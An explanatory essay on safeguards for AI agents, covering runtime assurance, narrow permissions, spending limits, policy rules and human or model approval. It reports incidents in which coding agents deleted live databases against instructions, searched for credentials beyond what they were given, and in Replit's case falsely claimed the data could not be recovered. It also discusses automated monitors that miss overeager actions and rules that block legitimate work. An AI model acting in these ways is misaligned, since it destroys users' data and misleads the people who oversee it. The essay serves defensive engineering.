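In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database despite being told to change nothing without permission. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had declared a "code freeze" while building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. The agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that this was false and that Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it.

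The freeze existed only as text in the model's input, so no software enforced it. The main missing safeguard was a barrier between the agent's work and the live data. SaaStr explains that the agent had direct access to the live database while developing the application, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned no results. That explanation is also model output, and the false claim about the rollback is a good reason not to rely on it.

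A similar accident in April 2026 caused a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent ran a delete command nobody had requested, without understanding how storage worked at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The command erased the live database and its backups, which were on the same storage volume.

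Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says that the agent had found a long-lived access token, valid for the whole account, on a developer's machine. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but not one made by a program. According to Tom's Hardware, the company recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to deletions made by programs.

| Safeguard | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
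|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent could change live data | The token covered the whole account |
| Separate test and live systems | Missing | Present, but the token worked in both |
| Confirmation before deleting | Only an instruction to the agent | None |
| Undo | Worked, though the agent denied it | Missing for commands from programs |

Nobody had foreseen why either agent would start deleting, but a token that couldn't delete live data would have prevented the loss whatever the cause.

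### A simple controller that can take over

Long before language models, aircraft engineers wanted to use controllers that were too complex to verify fully, but the aircraft had to stay safe even if a controller did something unexpected. Their solution, runtime assurance, uses a simpler mechanism that can override the complex controller.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A backup controller does much less, but engineers can verify that it keeps the machine safe. When a monitor detects that the machine is about to enter a dangerous state, a switch gives control to the backup. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter jets from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

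The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the machine safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting from that state, will keep the machine within its limits from then on. At each step, the monitor checks whether the machine would still be recoverable after the complex controller ran for one more interval. If it might not be, the monitor switches immediately.

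Suppose a drone with a top speed of 10 metres per second must not cross the edge of a field. Its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop from full speed. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can fly another metre before the next check. At full speed, the monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller once the drone is less than 11 metres from the edge. A monitor that switched at 8 metres would detect the danger, but too late to stop the drone from crossing the edge.

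According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a main controller that performs well in a wide range of conditions and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 sets out a recommended practice for runtime assurance. Its first edition, in 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. Under the standard, a developer can include a complex function, such as one based on machine learning, without verifying it to the level that its possible failures would normally require. The developer must instead verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions to that level, and show that they keep the aircraft within stated limits. This is far less work than verifying a neural network, which may not be possible at all.

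The guarantee depends on those simpler parts. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The machine has no protection if the operating system crashes and stops the monitor, or if the danger is one the monitor doesn't measure.

### How far behind should a car stay?

For some dangers, engineers can calculate the switching point exactly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of mathematical rules for driverless cars. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes its aim as rules that guarantee collision avoidance as a theorem. One of them sets the minimum distance to the car ahead, and *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula:

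d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead might brake as hard as B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second before it starts braking, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which takes two seconds to cover at the initial speed.

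A monitor can compare the actual gap with this minimum and apply the brakes if the gap is smaller, whatever the driving software had planned. But the theorem holds only if the numbers are right. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the minimum rises to 59 metres, and a monitor that still uses 40 metres could allow a collision.

Even with correct numbers, the rules can't prevent every crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced them, gives the example of a car surrounded by others, which can do nothing to stop one of them from driving into it. The rules therefore define a careful driver's duties to others, such as not hitting someone from behind, and are meant to keep the car from causing an accident. They also can't be too cautious, because a car that prepared for the worst every other driver might do would block traffic.

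### From aircraft to software

The shop can't calculate the last safe moment to stop a refund, as an engineer can from a drone's braking distance, but its engineers can usually list the tool calls that are hard to reverse. A monitor has to act just before such a call, while the shop can still recover. The monitor can be a few lines of ordinary code that compare the call with the order database. The backup can simply reject the call and pass the conversation to an employee.

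The check that limits harm must be outside the model, in the scaffold or the tool, because an instruction is only one of many things that influence the model's output. Lemkin said he had told Replit's agent eleven times, in capital letters, what not to do.

Narrow permissions prevent many accidents without a monitor. The refund agent needs to read orders and pay refunds but not delete orders, so its token shouldn't allow deletion. It also rarely needs a customer's street address. If the lookup tool returns only the town, the agent can't reveal the street address to an impostor, however persuasive.

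Permissions have to cover credentials the agent can find as well as those it was given. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists accidents and near misses with its own programming agent. In one, the agent met a login error and began searching files for other tokens it could use, much as the PocketOS agent found the one it used for deletion. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared system for a test copy. A token that expires after an hour and works only in the test system limits the damage from both.

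After Lemkin's accident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development and live databases automatically. Replit now gives each application both. The agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the live one. Its changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one when the user publishes the application. The user has to approve these changes first and can test them on a copy of the live system. This approval still matters because if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the renaming, the live data in that column are lost.

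### Spending limits and undo

A spending limit caps losses even before anyone notices a fault. With the shop's limit of $5,000 a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days costs at most $15,000 in refunds. Limits also help control the cost of running the agent. Before the deletion, Lemkin found that three and a half days of work on Replit had cost him $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

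The limit has to hold when several runs happen at once. Suppose the limit is $5,000 a day, the shop has paid $4,800 today, and ten runs each check the total before paying $200. Each payment would fit within the limit on its own, but together they bring the total to $6,800. To prevent this, the payment tool has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

An undo function can reverse mistakes that no rule anticipated, as long as somebody notices them in time. A 48-hour window for undoing a deletion is enough for a database whose loss stops a business at once. But if an agent deletes a rarely used archive on Friday evening and nobody looks for it until Monday, the window has closed. How useful an undo function is therefore depends on the alarms and traces described in the previous section.

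Backups need the same care. PocketOS kept its backups where one command could delete them along with the original data. In another accident in 2026, an agent deleted the database of the teacher Alexey Grigorev's course platform, DataTalks.Club, while trying to remove duplicates it had created. His cloud provider restored the database within 24 hours. Afterwards, he made more backups in more places, began testing every day that he could restore them, and turned on protection against deletion. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that none of these precautions changed the agent.

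Some actions can't be undone, but delaying them gives people time to cancel. The shop could hold every refund for an hour before sending it to the bank, so that an employee can stop a second refund for the same kettle. A delay can't help once a customer has read someone else's address, so the shop has to prevent that kind of harm from happening at all.

### Rules that check each action

Permissions are too coarse for many decisions. The refund agent must be able to pay some refunds but not others. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing more precise rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and a response. In their banking example, the event is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop, carry out a fixed action, or have the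 model reconsider.

Wang and colleagues tested such rules on an agent that controls a robot. One hazardous task was to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The rule for this task allowed pouring only onto items on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rules reduced the share of hazardous tasks the agent completed from as much as 79%, depending on the kind of hazard, to zero. They also reduced its success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

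That is a small drawback, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards they then tested. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robot caught only 71% of the hazards.

Rules can also make an agent more successful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark in Princeton's tests. The airline's tools carry out any correctly written request, even one that breaks the airline's policy. With GPT-4o mini, a small older model, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without producing an error message. Four rules, each a short program that reads the database before the agent changes anything, raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% and the chance of succeeding five times in a row from 8% to 26%. An agent that learns it can't cancel a booking may still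 find the right solution, but it has usually failed if it has already cancelled the booking.

The rules varied widely in accuracy. The rule on cancellations blocked 161 requests, all correctly, but a rule on baggage charges blocked 42 requests, of which 40 were legitimate. An agent can still fail its task after a correct block. On one task, the same rule blocked the agent repeatedly, and all five runs failed. In a test with a retailer's tools, which already rejected many forbidden requests, extra rules brought no benefit. A shop that controls its own payment tool could therefore build the rules directly into it.

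### The price in legitimate work

Writing rules by hand takes time, and a shop's refund policy may run to many pages. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model translate written policies into rules, then used ordinary software to check the rules for defects before using them. The checks were essential because the model made errors such as turning "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools needed for logging in. In one comparison without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

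With checked rules, the share of the agent's database changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. These figures depend heavily on how strictly one reads the policy's requirement that the customer confirm changes. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline figure without rules is 36.8%, but the improvement is still large. Success on the airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though for single runs this could be chance. Success on the retail tasks barely changed.

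Yu and colleagues also wrote security policies for four other kinds of work and measured how often the agent completed ordinary, harmless tasks.

| Kind of work | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team chat on Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. The rules made the agent nearly useless for Slack. Most of them let the agent send or change something only if the user had named the recipient or object. This precaution is sensible, but much office work requires acting on information the agent finds by reading. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only on the bill, the rule blocks the payment.

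Rules written for each task can be more precise. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the user's request and writes the rules before the agent starts work. If the user wants to refund whoever sent her money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's entries. Agents completed a few per cent fewer tasks with the rules than without them. But the model that writes the rules can misunderstand the request, and the rules will allow a user's own mistakes, such as asking the agent to delete the wrong file.

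### Harms that nobody listed

A rule covers only the situations its author thought of. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two parts of the policy that the translation had left out. One of those parts limits which card may receive a refund. The researchers counted only violations of the clauses they had encoded for measurement, so the true number may be higher.

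*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, warns that a rule can always give the same answer and still be wrong. Rules on tool calls also can't stop harmful advice, such as telling a customer that a scorched kettle is safe, because giving advice involves no tool call.

A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because anything its author forgot stays blocked. The pouring rule works this way, so it protects every object that isn't on the list, including ones nobody considered. But the agent also can't water a new kind of plant until someone adds it. This restriction seems worthwhile for deletions and payments, but it would mostly be a nuisance for reading product pages.

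### People approve out of habit

When no rule settles whether to allow an action, the scaffold can ask a person, but this works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reading them. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request during each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

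The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user and may have been less careful. The decline over the session is harder to explain by low stakes, and it suggests that each unnecessary question makes the important one less effective. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. People may pay more attention to a plan, or a plan may contain more to disagree with.

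Anthropic's alternative is to have a language model check each risky action. This check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It did worse in an earlier test where the danger was less obvious, missing 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions while blocking 0.4% of ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

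An outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up a project's branches, had much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 115 of 142 actions that overstepped the request went ahead, while the system blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. The published rates imply that about 51 of the 115 never reached the model that checks actions, because Claude Code lets some actions, such as edits to project files, skip it. These tests used different tasks and perhaps different versions, so their error rates aren't comparable. But they show that an automated check can be better than a tired person and still be unreliable when the instructions are vague. Anthropic recommends that people review risky changes to live systems.

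The shop would probably make the best use of a person's attention by asking a few questions a day, each with the facts needed to answer it. A person is much less likely to approve a duplicate refund by accident if the request reads "The agent paid this customer $40 for the same kettle four minutes ago. Pay again?" than if it reads "Approve refund?"

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these safeguards end by stopping the agent, which is safe only where standing still is safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup controller has to keep flying it. A car can stop, but in their driving tests Wang and colleagues count stopping in the fast lane because of an obstacle as a violation that their rules must prevent. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo cars that had stopped to wait for advice blocked fire engines.

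Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose a rule halts the refund agent after it has paid a customer but before it has marked the claim as settled. The next agent to open the claim finds no record of the payment and pays again. Engineers avoid this by treating the payment and the record as one transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. When two companies' systems are involved, such as a shop's and its payment provider's, the shop can attach a unique number to each refund so that the provider ignores a second request with the same number.

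Employees who take over from a stopped agent can also be overwhelmed, as Waymo's assistants were. A wait of a few hours is acceptable for a cracked kettle, but an agent that orders medication in a hospital can't simply put every order in a queue for employees, because a patient may be harmed if a dose doesn't arrive. Its developers have to decide beforehand which orders should continue when the agent stops, and test that arrangement as thoroughly as the agent itself.
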